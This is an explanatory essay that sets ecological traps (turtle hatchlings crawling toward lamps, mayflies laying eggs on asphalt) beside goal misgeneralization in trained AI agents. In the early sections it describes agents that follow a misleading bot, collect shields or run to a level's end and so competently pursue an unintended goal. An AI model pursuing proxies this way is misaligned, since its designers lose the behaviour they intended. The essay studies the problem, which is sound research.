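# Telling faulty perception from faulty goals when a trained agent pursues the wrong target

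## What it means for an agent to pursue the wrong target

Male giant jewel beetles recognise a mate by her size, red-brown colour and bumpy texture. In Australia, they mobbed discarded brown beer bottles with bumps around the base and ignored fertile females nearby (Robertson and Blumstein, 2019, *How to disarm an evolutionary trap*). An AI agent in a simulated three-dimensional world learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, mostly by following an expert bot. When a new bot visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully, despite repeated penalties (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022, *Goal Misgeneralization*). Both the beetles and the agent competently pursued the wrong target. The fault in the beetle's case may be that it mistook the bottle for a female, or that it perceived the bottle correctly and pursued it anyway.

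Two fields have studied such errors, mostly separately. Ecologists have written since 1972 about "ecological traps", poor habitats that animals choose at least as readily as better ones. Machine-learning researchers have studied a similar error since 2021, at first in agents that play simple video games, and call it goal misgeneralization. Repairing the behaviour requires knowing whether perception or goals are at fault, because better information about bottles would help a beetle that has misidentified one but not a beetle that actually wants bottles.

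### Four explanations of the same behaviour

Most people explain an animal's pursuit of the wrong target as faulty perception. The agent seeks what it always sought, but in new conditions it detects the target where it is absent or misses it where it is present. This is "perceptual misgeneralization". Robertson and Blumstein assume this explanation for the beetles, writing that males perceived the bottles to be large, fecund females. They may well be right, but observers saw only that males were on bottles and left females alone. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* (2019) describes a miss by fathead minnows, which in murky water do not see a new predator well enough to learn to respond to it.

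An agent with a faulty goal identifies things correctly but seeks something other than the intended or useful target. A beetle with this fault would seek big, brown, bumpy objects, which were nearly always females until the bottles arrived. *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a forum post on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI with the same kind of fault. It has an accurate concept of human happiness, but its training has tied its actions to a different concept.

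Shah and colleagues put the sphere agent in this class and describe its goal as following its partner bot. They point out that the agent received its past reward as an observation, so it had information it could have used to tell that the order was wrong. But the fault could also be perceptual. The agent might still be pursuing the correct order and taking the bot's path as a sign of it, having never been trained to treat repeated penalties as evidence against the bot.

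An agent that has completely lost its competence looks quite different from one that competently pursues the wrong target. When Shah and colleagues flipped the same agent's view of the world upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. This is called capability failure, meaning that the agent no longer acts competently towards anything. Partial loss is harder to spot, because an agent that blunders into the wrong place half the time can look like one that partly prefers it.

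The remaining possibility is that the agent never had a target. A fixed link between stimulus and movement can look purposeful as long as the surroundings suit it. Cofnas (2016), in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*, discusses marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets draw them towards geomagnetic north, which also means down into the oxygen-poor water they need. In the southern hemisphere, a northern bacterium would swim up, away from that water. Cofnas describes this as misrepresenting where the oxygen-poor water is, but a cell turned by a magnet and pushed by a flagellum would move the same way without seeking anything. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar distinction between "agents", whose behaviour a goal explains well, and "devices", which only follow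 a rule.

Checking whether an agent chooses consistently helps test this last explanation. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents to reach particular objects and then offered them pairs of objects in new mazes. They gave each object a single score per agent, and these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. Nothing in the training required such consistent preferences. The result makes it unlikely that these agents were merely acting aimlessly, but the scores don't show whether an agent values an unfamiliar object or mistakes it for a familiar one.

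### How behaviour becomes tied to a cue

A cue is a detectable feature that an agent uses as a sign of something it cannot check directly. Robertson and Hutto (2006) explain why animals depend on cues in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*. A bird has to choose a nest site before it can know how many predators will turn up or how much food there will be when the chicks hatch, so it goes by something it can already see, such as the density of shrubs. Natural selection acts on the number of surviving young, so it favours whatever response to shrubs has tended to increase that number. For the bird, the link between shrubs and safety can be entirely accidental.

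A cockroach relies on a single cue to escape a toad, the gust of air from the toad's strike, while reed warblers weigh egg size, timing and sightings of cuckoos before they reject an egg. According to *Error management, reliability and cognitive evolution*, which takes this contrast from the philosopher Kim Sterelny, a one-cue system does well where the cue is simple and reliable, and less well where different things give off the same signal.

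Reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the AI cases, has a similar structure. The designer supplies a reward, and training adjusts the agent's policy (the learned rule that turns observations into actions) towards whatever earned reward in the training conditions. Any feature that accompanied the rewarded thing, called a proxy, can end up steering the policy. Langosco and colleagues expect trained agents to learn proxies that are simpler to detect than the real target, or that appear more often and so give more frequent guidance.

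A small grid game in Shah and colleagues' paper shows the process. An agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which brought no reward but destroyed a monster on contact. The researchers trained the agent in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were nearly always present, so always collecting shields worked almost as well as collecting them only under threat. When they then let it play for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have been collecting apples. In training it had been rewarded for apples and never for shields, so the information that could have separated the two policies was available, but the difference between them had too little effect on the score. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps, long enough to include some time without monsters, did not make the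 error.

Training resembles evolution in that both respond only to results, so both will favor any cue that produces them. They differ in what makes a target wrong. The grid game's designer intended the agent to want apples, whereas no one intended the beetle to want anything, and biologists judge its choice by survival and offspring.

### Ecological and evolutionary traps

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, defined an ecological trap as a poor choice of habitat based on cues that used to correlate with habitat quality. They used "evolutionary trap" for the wider class of decisions that are now harmful because they rely on a once-useful cue, including decisions about food, mates or timing. Turtle hatchlings that crawl inland towards beachfront lamps are in an evolutionary trap but not an ecological one, because they are navigating rather than choosing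 a habitat.

Robertson and Hutto turned the narrower idea into three conditions that a field study must demonstrate. First, the animals must prefer one habitat to another, or choose the two equally. Second, a reasonable measure of survival or breeding must differ between the habitats. Third, the animals that settle in the preferred habitat, or in one of two equally preferred ones, must do worse than they would have done elsewhere.

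Preference is the hard part to measure, because a crowded habitat may not be the one animals prefer. Dominant animals can drive the rest out of the place they all favour. Robertson and Hutto therefore look for other signs of preference: which habitat migrants fill first in spring, where the dominant individuals live, how faithfully animals return, how steady their numbers stay from year to year, and which habitat they pick in a choice experiment.

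A trap can arise because the cue grows stronger, because the habitat gets worse, or because both happen together. Robertson and Hutto illustrate the last two cases with an insect-eating bird that settles wherever the leaves look fresh and green. Foresters spray part of a wood against insects, which removes the bird's food without changing how the leaves look. The bird settles in the sprayed and unsprayed parts equally often, which makes this an equal-preference trap. If the spray also makes the leaves glisten, the bird prefers the sprayed part, and the trap is severe. A stronger cue alone can produce either kind. If managers plant shrubs in a poor habitat until it looks as good as a better one, birds will choose the two equally often, and if the managers plant still more, birds will prefer the poor one. Severe traps probably do more damage to a population because they draw animals out of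 good habitat.

By this standard the evidence in 2006 was thin. Robertson and Hutto reviewed 45 papers whose authors had claimed an ecological trap or that others had cited as evidence of one. Only eight measured preference acceptably; eighteen relied on density. Goldeneye ducks did prefer nest sites near the forest edge, but the preference did them no detectable harm. Five papers met all three criteria, and Robertson and Hutto rated three of these as strong because they had replicated plots or trials. Two of the strong papers concern insects that treat asphalt and oil as water. In the third, researchers cut clearings with differing amounts of forest edge. Older male indigo buntings favoured the clearings with more edge and returned to them in later years, but the birds there raised fewer young.

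Robertson and Blumstein's 2019 search found 594 papers, of which 43 qualified, covering 100 species. That number is much larger than the earlier five, but the two counts measure different things. Robertson and Blumstein required evidence that animals preferred a poor option (or liked it equally) and that it affected survival or breeding, and they included every kind of trap, not only habitat traps. They also counted only species whose conservation status the International Union for Conservation of Nature had assessed, so the total excludes well-studied traps in other species.

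None of these criteria covers what the animal took the habitat for. A bunting that takes forest edge as a sign of good nesting habitat and one that is drawn to edges for their own sake will settle in the same clearing and lose as many chicks. *The influence of potential stressors on oviposition site selection*, a study of where midges lay their eggs, says that researchers have put more effort into documenting traps than into studying the sensory or cognitive mechanisms behind them. The term "perceptual trap" can also mislead, because ecologists use it when an animal avoids good habitat for any reason.

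Cofnas comes closest to drawing the missing distinction. Among the ways a changed environment can defeat an evolved trait, he separates those that make an organism misrepresent its surroundings from those in which its use of a representation no longer brings the right result. When a jackdaw reared by people courts humans, Cofnas counts that as misrepresentation. But this follows from the theory he adopts, on which an inner state represents whatever must be the case for the response to do its evolutionary job. The jackdaw's state then means "potential mate" by definition, so no experiment on the bird could show that it had correctly recognised a human and courted one anyway.

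### Goal misgeneralization, and where perception fits

AI researchers use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent stays competent in conditions that differ from training ("out of distribution") but acts as if it were pursuing a different objective from the intended one. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended task. Their provisional test is whether a little further tuning would get it to do that task. The agent's behaviour only has to fit some other goal well, and the agent need not have an inner goal or desire.

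An agent can learn to pursue the wrong target even when its designers specify the reward correctly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game agent that was rewarded if and only if it collected a coin, but learned to run to the end of the level.

Pursuing the wrong target is usually contrasted with capability failure. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) names these as the two ways a policy can fail outside its training conditions, and gives a practical reason to distinguish them. An agent might plan with one model of how the world works and another of what is rewarding. If its model of reward is biased, improving its model of the world can make matters worse, because the agent then plans more skilfully towards the wrong goal.

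Dividing failures into capability failures and goal failures leaves perceptual error without a clear place. Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in an unfamiliar position, which is a perceptual error. They also say that capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment behaves, and goals to understanding what is rewarded, but recognising a coin is not obviously either. In Shah and colleagues' example of the upside-down agent, only the agent's input was disturbed, yet this counts as a capability failure because its behaviour collapsed. The same sort of fault can therefore be classed as either a capability failure or a goal failure, depending on how orderly the resulting behaviour looks.

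*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a thesis on agents that set their own targets and plan towards them. Such agents can hold false beliefs about which targets they can reach. The thesis argues that reducing these beliefs reduces both capability failure and goal misgeneralization, because judging a target takes competence and an agent that judges well will favour fewer bad targets. If that is right, a false belief can contribute to either kind of failure, so classifying the failure does not identify its cause.

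### Two agents at a shiny surface

A simple expected-value calculation shows what would distinguish the two faults. An action's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its worth. Two thirsty agents see a shiny surface. Walking away is worth zero, so each agent will approach if the expected value of approaching is above zero.

Agent A wants water. It values water at +1 and anything else at −1, and it thinks the surface is water with probability 0.95. Its expected value for approaching is

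0.95 × (+1) + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.90.

Agent B values shine itself at 0.90 and doesn't value water. It can see that the surface shines, so it approaches. Both agents approach equally eagerly, so watching them do so, however many times, can't show which is which.

Now let evidence arrive that cuts the probability of water to 0.05. Agent A's sum becomes

0.05 × (+1) + 0.95 × (−1) = −0.90,

and it leaves. Agent B may accept every word of the evidence. The surface still shines, its value is still 0.90, and B stays.

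The evidence must indicate whether there is water without changing the shine. If the experimenter dulls the surface, both agents may turn away, which doesn't distinguish them. The evidence must also be strong enough to change what A does. Agent A began with odds of 19 to 1 in favour of water and will keep approaching until the odds fall below even, so it needs a signal more than 19 times as likely from a dry surface as from a wet one. (Lowering its probability of water to 0.05 takes a factor of 361.) After a signal only ten times as likely, A still puts the chance of water at about two in three and keeps approaching, as B does.

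Staying is therefore weaker evidence than leaving. An agent that wants water but cannot perceive the new signal will stay, and so will a simple device that moves towards shine and pursues nothing. An agent that leaves promptly, with the shine unchanged and no time to develop new preferences, shows that something besides shine was guiding it. Biologists and AI researchers have run versions of this test on turtles, insects, toads and trained networks. These tests differ mainly in how well the experimenters changed one thing while keeping the other constant.

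## Sea turtle hatchlings that crawl towards lamps

Sea turtles bury their eggs on beaches. The young usually dig themselves out at night and crawl straight to the water, but where lamps shine behind the beach, many crawl inland, where predators, cars or dehydration kill them. The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission (FWC) says in *Artificial Lighting and Sea Turtle Hatchling Behavior* that thousands of hatchlings die this way in Florida each year. Biologists have run experiments on this evolutionary trap since the 1960s and understand the cues fairly well, but it is harder to say what goal the hatchling is pursuing.

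### How a hatchling finds the sea

The Lohmann Lab concludes in *Sea-Finding by Hatchling Sea Turtles* that hatchlings find the sea by what they can see around them. They don't inherit a fixed compass direction. Researchers once moved green turtle hatchlings from the east coast of Costa Rica to the west coast, and the hatchlings crawled west to the sea, though crawling west at home would have taken them inland.

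Hatchlings can tell sea from land mainly by a difference in light. The night sky is visible right down to the water over the sea, while dunes and plants hide the lowest part of the sky on the landward side, so the horizon is usually brightest over the sea.

In *Wavelength Preferences and Brightness Cues in the Water Finding Behaviour of Sea Turtles* (1968), Mrosovsky and Shettleworth studied how 1,116 green turtle hatchlings responded to brightness in 1,927 trials. Given blue and red lights of equal energy, the hatchlings preferred the blue, but they switched to the red when it was bright enough. Pure blue or green light was no more attractive than a mixture that contained red and had more energy overall. The researchers concluded that brightness matters more than colour. They added that the hatchlings might also slightly prefer blue, because the red had to be brighter than electrical recordings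 from turtles' eyes would predict.

They also covered one eye of some hatchlings, which then circled towards the side of the open eye. A hatchling would do this if it compared the total light reaching each eye and turned towards the brighter side until the two matched. On a natural beach, this rule would leave it facing the middle of the open horizon, which is where the hatchlings headed when the researchers put large obstructions on the beach. With the right eye covered, the left side is always brighter, so the hatchling would keep turning left. If it also turned faster in stronger light, it would turn quickly while the open eye faced the sea and slowly while that eye faced the dunes, and its circles would drift along the shore. Mrosovsky and Shettleworth saw some progress along the shore.

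Hatchlings measure brightness coarsely. Mrosovsky (1978), in *Orientation Mechanisms of Marine Turtles*, describes the measurement as an average over a wide field of view and about one second. The field is wide from side to side but shallow from top to bottom, so light near the horizon counts for much more than light from overhead. This is why hatchlings can crawl to the sea without following a high moon.

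Hatchlings respond to the height of the horizon as well as to brightness. In 1992 Michael Salmon, Jeanette Wyneken and colleagues tethered hatchlings in the middle of an arena, where they could crawl in any direction, and varied the height of dark silhouettes around them, the slope of the floor, and the strength and direction of the light. According to the summary in the Lohmann Lab's *Sea-Finding Experiment*, hatchlings move towards brighter light and away from the tall silhouettes of dunes and vegetation. Horizon height may matter more than brightness. Lohmann and Lohmann (1996), in *Orientation and open sea navigation in sea turtles*, suggest that hatchlings normally crawl towards the lowest illuminated horizon, and perhaps choose the brightest only when the horizon is equally high all round.

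### What a lamp changes

Natural light at night comes from a broad stretch of sky, but a lamp behind the beach sends strong light from a single direction, close to the horizon, where hatchlings are most sensitive to light. A hatchling that turns until both eyes receive equal light will therefore face the lamp. Lit buildings can also make the dark shape of the dunes harder to see.

Tuxbury and Salmon (2005), in *Competitive interactions between artificial lighting and natural cues during seafinding*, set the two cues against each other in a laboratory arena. They placed a lamp and a dark silhouette, which stood for a dune, on the arena's "land" side. The lamp disrupted the hatchlings' crawl to the "sea" when the silhouette was low, but not when it was high. When the researchers dimmed the lamp, the low silhouette was enough to keep the hatchlings on course.

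Field records from Florida are consistent with this. McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, analysed 1,048 nests from which loggerheads emerged between 2018 and 2023. At 377 of them (36 percent), at least five hatchlings left tracks that strayed from the route to the sea. An average of 54 percent of the hatchlings from these nests strayed, and 39 percent of those that strayed still reached the water. In a typical year, hatchlings strayed from 49 percent of nests in the middle of the beach but only 29 percent of those on the upper beach, which is closer to the buildings. McNally and colleagues think that the dunes next to the upper nests hide some of the lamps and provide a dark silhouette. They had no measurements of the dunes or lamps at each nest, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

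Hatchlings also strayed more on dark nights. The moon was on average 40 percent illuminated when they went astray and 60 percent when they did not. A bright moon may help by making the lamp stand out less. Suppose 2 units of light reach a hatchling from the sea and 6 from the land, where the lamp is, so the land is three times as bright. If a full moon adds 20 units to each side, the totals become 22 and 26, and the land is less than a fifth brighter.

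### Lamps still attract hatchlings in the water

Once in the sea, hatchlings swim hard for about a day to get away from the coast, where predators are common. Lohmann and Lohmann identify the direction of the waves as the hatchlings' main cue at this stage. Turtles also have a magnetic compass. Three field studies have found that lamps can still endanger hatchlings after they reach the water.

For *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* (2016), Thums, Whiting and colleagues glued acoustic transmitters to 40 green turtle hatchlings in Western Australia and followed them through a grid of 36 underwater receivers. They released half in the dark and half with a 400-watt lamp shining from a boat moored at the edge of the grid. In the dark, the hatchlings fanned out from the beach. With the lamp on, 14 of the 16 whose tracks the researchers could plot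 swam to it. Hatchlings in the lit trials stayed in the area for about 19.5 minutes, compared with 15.8 in the dark trials, though they swam no more slowly. They eventually left the lamp and continued out to sea.

Lamps on land can bring hatchlings back to the beach. For *The effect of on-shore light pollution on sea-turtle hatchlings* (2017), Truscott, Booth and Limpus released marked hatchlings into the sea at Heron Island, Queensland, and then searched the lit parts of the beach for them. Some had returned in two thirds of the trials on moonless nights, but in none of the trials on moonlit nights. The researchers estimated that these returns reduced the number of hatchlings getting offshore from the island that season by between 1.0 and 2.4 percent.

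The effect was larger in Barbados. For *Impacts of coastal development on hawksbill hatchling survival and swimming success*, Harewood and Horrocks (2007) tethered 485 hawksbill hatchlings to floats with light sticks and followed them offshore. Among the hatchlings that predators did not take, 33 percent from lit beaches swam 100 metres out within 20 minutes, compared with 69 percent from dark beaches. Sixteen hatchlings, all from lit beaches, ended up back on the sand. Another 28 set off well from dark beaches but seemed confused by the lights of neighbouring beaches or headlands, some of which came into view only when the hatchlings were well offshore. No lamp had misled these hatchlings on the sand, so the lights must have affected them in the water. The west coast of Barbados is calm, and Harewood and Horrocks suggest that light may override waves as a cue when the waves are weak.

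### Is the lamp mistaken for the sea?

A hatchling that crawls to a lamp has correctly picked out the brightest thing on the horizon, even though its eyes are mostly suited to bright conditions, as the Society for Integrative and Comparative Biology (SICB) reports in *Leatherback Sea Turtles Struggle to Find the Ocean on Moonless Nights*. If perception is at fault, the hatchling is trying to reach the water and mistakes the lamp for the open horizon above the water. If the goal is at fault, the hatchling is seeking brightness, which nearly always led to the sea on an unlit beach.

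Tuxbury and Salmon's arena comes close to the test with the two thirsty agents. The high silhouette was better evidence of where land lay, and the hatchlings crawled to the "sea" even though the lamp stayed on. Animals that sought only brightness should have gone to the lamp, unless the silhouette blocked some of its light. But hatchlings might be attracted to bright things and repelled by tall dark ones, with no further target. They would then follow whichever influence was stronger, and would behave just like hatchlings weighing evidence about where the sea was.

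A result from Florida is also hard to explain by brightness alone. Blair Witherington and Karen Bjorndal found in 1991 that loggerhead hatchlings in a Y-shaped maze crawled away from intense yellow light. *To sea in the dark* (King, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment and a later repeat in eastern Australia, where loggerheads crawled towards yellow light. The Florida turtles can see yellow light well, because it is close to the wavelengths their eyes are most sensitive to.

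Harewood and Horrocks report that adult female hawksbills in Barbados tend to avoid the wide, lit middle of a bay and nest on the narrow, darker beaches at its edges. Witherington notes in *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?* that lamps can deter females from nesting and can also disorient them. So a female may avoid a lamp when choosing where to lay, but the same lamp may mislead her later, presumably as she tries to return to the water. We would expect this if turtles used light as a sign of different things at different times. It is strong evidence against a general liking for light, but much weaker evidence against a liking that operates only while a turtle is looking for the sea, which a hatchling a few minutes old might well have.

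Field studies show that light still attracts hatchlings in the water, which weakens the evidence from their switch to waves. An animal that wanted brightness would have no reason to respond to waves, but Thums and colleagues judged that light influenced their hatchlings more than wave direction did. That these hatchlings later left the lamp doesn't settle the matter either. They may have found that it was not the open horizon, but the lamp faced the beach, so any hatchling that swam past the boat would have left the beam behind.

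In a laboratory experiment, loggerhead hatchlings saw a light in either the east or the west and then swam in darkness. They kept swimming towards where the light had been, and when the researchers reversed the magnetic field around them, their course shifted to match. An attraction to brightness cannot explain why a hatchling holds a course in the dark. It seems to have used the light to set a compass course, which is useful only if the light marks the way out to sea. Harewood and Horrocks describe a related experiment by Lorne and Salmon in which hatchlings entered water without waves. Those that had crawled to the sea swam away from the shore, but those that light had misdirected for two hours could not.

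These results favour the view that hatchlings mistake the lamp for a sign of the sea's direction. They don't rule out a simpler explanation, in which one mechanism turns the animal towards light and another sets its compass to whatever heading it has recently held. Like the bacteria with magnets, such a hatchling would have no target to be mistaken about. Researchers could learn more by testing whether hatchlings stop following a lamp once it has failed to lead them to the sea. One of the tagged turtles in Western Australia swam to the lamp, returned to shore, and then set out again without going near the lamp. A turtle that had learned from its mistake would behave this way, but this was a single animal, and Thums and colleagues considered it disoriented.

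### Shields, red lamps and dunes

Measures to protect the hatchlings remove the light, change its colour or strengthen the natural cues. Florida's guidelines recommend shielded lamps that point downwards and emit only wavelengths of 560 nanometres or longer (amber or red).

The best recent evidence is about the colour of the light. King and colleagues tested six commercial LED streetlights on a dark beach in Queensland on nights around the new moon. They released about 50 hatchlings at a time in the middle of a ring ten metres across and counted how many fell into each part of the trench around it. The lamp stood at a right angle to the direction of the sea. They considered a lamp suitable if at least 90 percent of the hatchlings still headed seawards.

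| Lamp, tested on loggerheads | Result |
|---|---|
| Red, peak at 625 nm | Suitable at every setting, even with four lamps 25 m away |
| Amber | 37 percent crawled to the lamp at 25 m; suitable from 50 m |
| White, 2500 K, 40 W | Unsuitable at 25 m; suitable from 50 m |
| White, 2700 K or 3000 K, 24 W | Unsuitable at 25 and 50 m; suitable from 75 m |
| White, 3000 K, 70 W | Unsuitable up to 75 m; suitable at 100 m |

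With three or four red lamps at 25 metres, the hatchlings' directions differed detectably from those in the dark, though nearly all still headed for the sea. The beach has a tall, dark line of trees behind it, planted in the 1980s. Given what Tuxbury and Salmon found about silhouettes, the same lamps might mislead more hatchlings where the land behind the beach is low. The amber lamp was suitable at every distance for flatback turtles, but that result comes from a single clutch.

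Dimming has had mixed results. It restored the seaward crawl in Tuxbury and Salmon's arena, but *The Effect of Light Pollution on the Sea Finding Behavior of Green Turtle Hatchlings on Lanyu Island, Taiwan* describes field trials in which a strong lamp had no more effect than a weak one, while white light had more effect than yellow. Two strengths are too few to show where a safe level might lie. Gomez Isaza, Jones and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 publications in *The effect of artificial light at night* and called for research to establish safe levels for lamps of different colours. They also wanted more studies of how straying affects hatchlings, since the long-term effect on turtle populations is still unclear.

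There is much less evidence for light barriers around individual nests. In Pinellas County, hatchlings strayed from five of the 23 nests that had barriers (22 percent), compared with 36 percent of the rest. With so few nests, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the people who installed the barriers may have chosen the most brightly lit spots. McNally and colleagues draw no conclusion from it.

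Tuxbury and Salmon recommend rebuilding dunes as well as reducing light, especially where some lamps have to stay. McNally and colleagues agree but warn that vegetation on the dunes may attract predators and that residents may object to losing their view of the sea. The county has already built dunes in several places, mainly to protect property, but nobody has yet compared the hatchlings' tracks from before and after construction.

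Most of these measures would work whether the fault is in the hatchlings' perception or in their goal. Shielding a lamp removes both a false sign of the sea and the brightness that a light-seeking hatchling would pursue. A red lamp may work because it looks less like the open horizon or because hatchlings find red less attractive. Dunes could be more informative, because they show more clearly where the land is, and a hatchling that sought only brightness would ignore this. But dunes also block lamps from view, so researchers could learn about the hatchlings' goal from a restored beach only if they kept the amount of lamplight reaching the sand the same.

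## Aquatic insects that lay eggs on asphalt and solar panels

Experiments on water insects have isolated a misleading cue more clearly than the work on turtles has. *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads* (Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics, 1998) describes six species of mayfly that swarmed, mated and laid eggs on a dry road near Budapest, a few metres from the creek they had emerged from. A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none of the eggs she lays on a road survive. The road attracts mayflies because it reflects polarized light much as water does. Ecologists call this "polarized light pollution", and dark cars, windows and solar panels also cause it.

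### How insects find water by polarized light

Light is a wave whose electric field vibrates at right angles to the direction of travel. In direct sunlight it vibrates equally in all such directions, while in polarized light one direction dominates. Many insects can see this difference, though people hardly can.

A smooth, level surface reflects horizontally vibrating light better than light vibrating at right angles to it, which we can call vertical for short. At one particular angle, the Brewster angle, it reflects only the horizontal part. For water, this angle is about 53 degrees from the vertical. The degree of polarization measures how far the horizontal part dominates. If H and V are the amounts of horizontal and vertical light, it is

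(H − V) / (H + V).

Suppose a pond's surface reflects 10 units of light, all horizontally polarized. If the water is so dark that no light comes out of it, the degree of polarization is 100 percent. A pale bottom sends some light back up through the surface, and refraction makes that light mainly vertically polarized. If this light adds 4 horizontal units and 6 vertical ones, the degree of polarization falls to (14 − 6) / (14 + 6), or 40 percent. Dark, deep water therefore polarizes light more strongly than shallow water over pale stones.

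*Susceptibility to ecological traps is similar among closely related taxa* (Robertson, Keddy-Hector and colleagues, 2018) reports that natural waters usually polarize 30 to 80 percent of the light they reflect, while some artificial surfaces polarize 95 percent or more. Before people made such surfaces, water was almost the only thing on land that strongly polarized light horizontally. More than 300 species of aquatic insects, including mayflies and dragonflies, are attracted to horizontally polarized light when they look for water.

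### Mayflies over a dry road

Kriska and colleagues laid sheets of different materials on the road at dusk, when mayflies were swarming above it. They counted how many mayflies landed on a ten-centimetre square of each sheet in 30 seconds, and repeated the counts through the evening. The table shows the total of 24 such counts for one species on 11 May 1997. Some insects probably landed more than once.

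| Surface | Brightness, relative to foil | Degree of polarization | Landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | 651 |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | 29 |
| Shiny aluminium foil | 100% | 3% | 12 |
| Matt white cloth | 100% | 3% | 2 |

The black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic, so mayflies attracted to darkness should have landed on both. Mayflies attracted to brightness should have chosen the foil or the white cloth. On another evening, a slightly shiny black cloth that polarized 15 percent of its reflected light received 38 landings, compared with 217 on the plastic. Kriska and colleagues concluded that mayflies begin to respond when polarization is between 9 and 15 percent.

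Heat cannot explain the choice, because the sheets were equally warm. Smell is also unlikely, because the researchers tested white plastic made of the same polyethylene as the black, and in one evening they counted 530 landings on the black sheet and 10 on the white. They did not measure wind or humidity at each sheet, but they randomly shuffled the sheets' positions so that a draught or a damp spot would not consistently favour one material.

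The direction of polarization also mattered. The swarm followed the black plastic when the researchers carried it level through the air, but ignored it when they held it upright, so that it no longer reflected horizontally polarized light. Mayflies that the researchers netted over the plastic and released over other materials flew back to the plastic.

When the mayflies roosted after swarming, they landed on all the materials about equally often, so their attraction to polarized light seems to be tied to breeding. *Lamp-Lit Bridges as Dual Light-Traps for the Night-Swarming Mayfly, Ephoron virgo* (Szaz, Horvath and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar pattern on a bridge over the Danube. Females laid eggs on the asphalt, but young males that landed to moult mostly chose pale concrete, which hardly polarizes light. When the researchers set up lamps over the river, horizontally polarized light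 attracted five to ten times as many mayflies as equally bright unpolarized light.

Kriska and colleagues used only black, white and grey materials, so they could not say whether colour matters. For Robertson and Horváth (2018), in *Color polarization vision mediates the strength of an evolutionary trap*, the question was whether insects look for polarized light of a particular colour at night. They hung three kinds of lamp over black and white trays of oil beside rivers in New York State and caught 75,992 insects. The black trays polarized the lamplight strongly and the white ones only weakly. Most families of aquatic insects preferred some lamps to others, but they responded to the colour of the unpolarized light. Only non-biting midges also responded to colour in the polarized light. For most families, then, a lamp's colour can make a false pond more attractive without being part of how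 the insect recognises water. (Insects also fly to lamps for other reasons, which the next section takes up.)

### Mantids that carry a parasite to the road

Asphalt also attracts mantids infected with hairworms, although mantids don't need water for their own young. Hairworms grow inside mantids but breed in water, and infected mantids walk to water and jump in. Sawada, Sato and colleagues (2024), in *A potential evolutionary trap for the extended phenotype of a nematomorph parasite*, found that these mantids are attracted to strongly polarized light. Such light is a good sign of permanent water, which the worms need because their larvae die if their pool dries out. In 30 bodies of water in Japan, the permanent ones polarized an average of 38 percent of reflected light and the temporary ones only 13 percent, while brightness did not distinguish the two.

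Infected mantids given a choice of lights tended to go to the more strongly polarized one. In a greenhouse with four pools, they entered the more polarizing pools more often than the one that polarized only 2 percent of the light. In a similar experiment with pieces of road, they walked on asphalt, which polarized 31 percent, more often than on any of three kinds of cement, which polarized 3 to 19 percent.

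More than 80 percent of the mantids that the researchers collected on asphalt were infected, compared with fewer than 20 percent of those in trees. They also found more than 100 dead worms in each of two years on about 500 metres of road in Osaka. The difference in infection rates alone would be weak evidence, since infected mantids might wander more and end up on every kind of road. The greenhouse experiment makes that explanation less likely.

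Sawada and colleagues think that infected mantids have trouble telling asphalt from permanent water, which assumes that the mantids are looking for water. But the worm benefits from anything that gets its host into a lasting pool. An attraction to strongly polarized light would be enough, even if the mantid neither wanted water nor believed any was there. If so, an infected mantid on a road has not mistaken it for water, even though the worm fails to reach the water it needs.

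### Why a preference is not enough

The mayflies in Kriska and colleagues' study must have been ranking surfaces, not just sorting them into water and land. Light reflected from the dry road was about 31 percent polarized, while light from a plastic sheet was 55 percent polarized. A few square metres of the plastic attracted all the mayflies swarming over the road for tens of metres around. If mayflies merely confused asphalt with water, treating every surface above, say, 15 percent polarization as water, they should choose such surfaces equally often and would have had no reason to leave the road for the plastic.

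This was a preference for one dry surface over another. Kriska and colleagues argued that asphalt can attract mayflies more than the creek does, because the creek's ripples and pale stones made its polarization patchy and often weak. But their choice tests did not include water. The average figures for roads also fall within the natural range for water, so asphalt may often be an equal-preference trap and only sometimes a severe one.

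Robertson and colleagues set out trays of oil with degrees of polarization of 16, 28, 51, 87 and 99 percent beside five rivers and caught 6,720 flies. In all seven families they analysed, catches generally rose with polarization and were highest in trays that polarized light more strongly than natural water does. In two families, however, catches dropped somewhat between 87 and 99 percent.

Catches probably rise because individual flies prefer stronger polarization. They could also rise without such a preference if each fly had its own threshold for recognising water, since a more polarizing tray would exceed more flies' thresholds. But to explain the extra catches at 87 percent, many flies would need thresholds above 51 percent, and those flies would fail to recognise a good deal of real water.

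Such a preference still fits either a perceptual fault or a faulty goal. Forgan, Cohen Suárez and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the visual cues of an evolutionary trap for aquatic insects*, suggest that stronger polarization can indicate deeper or calmer water, and the Japanese measurements show that it can indicate permanent water. An insect that followed the rule "the stronger the polarization, the better the water" would choose well among natural ponds. It would badly overrate a black tray, because nothing in its ancestors' surroundings would have limited the rule to the range of polarization found in nature. An insect that sought strong polarization for its own sake would choose the same ponds and tray.

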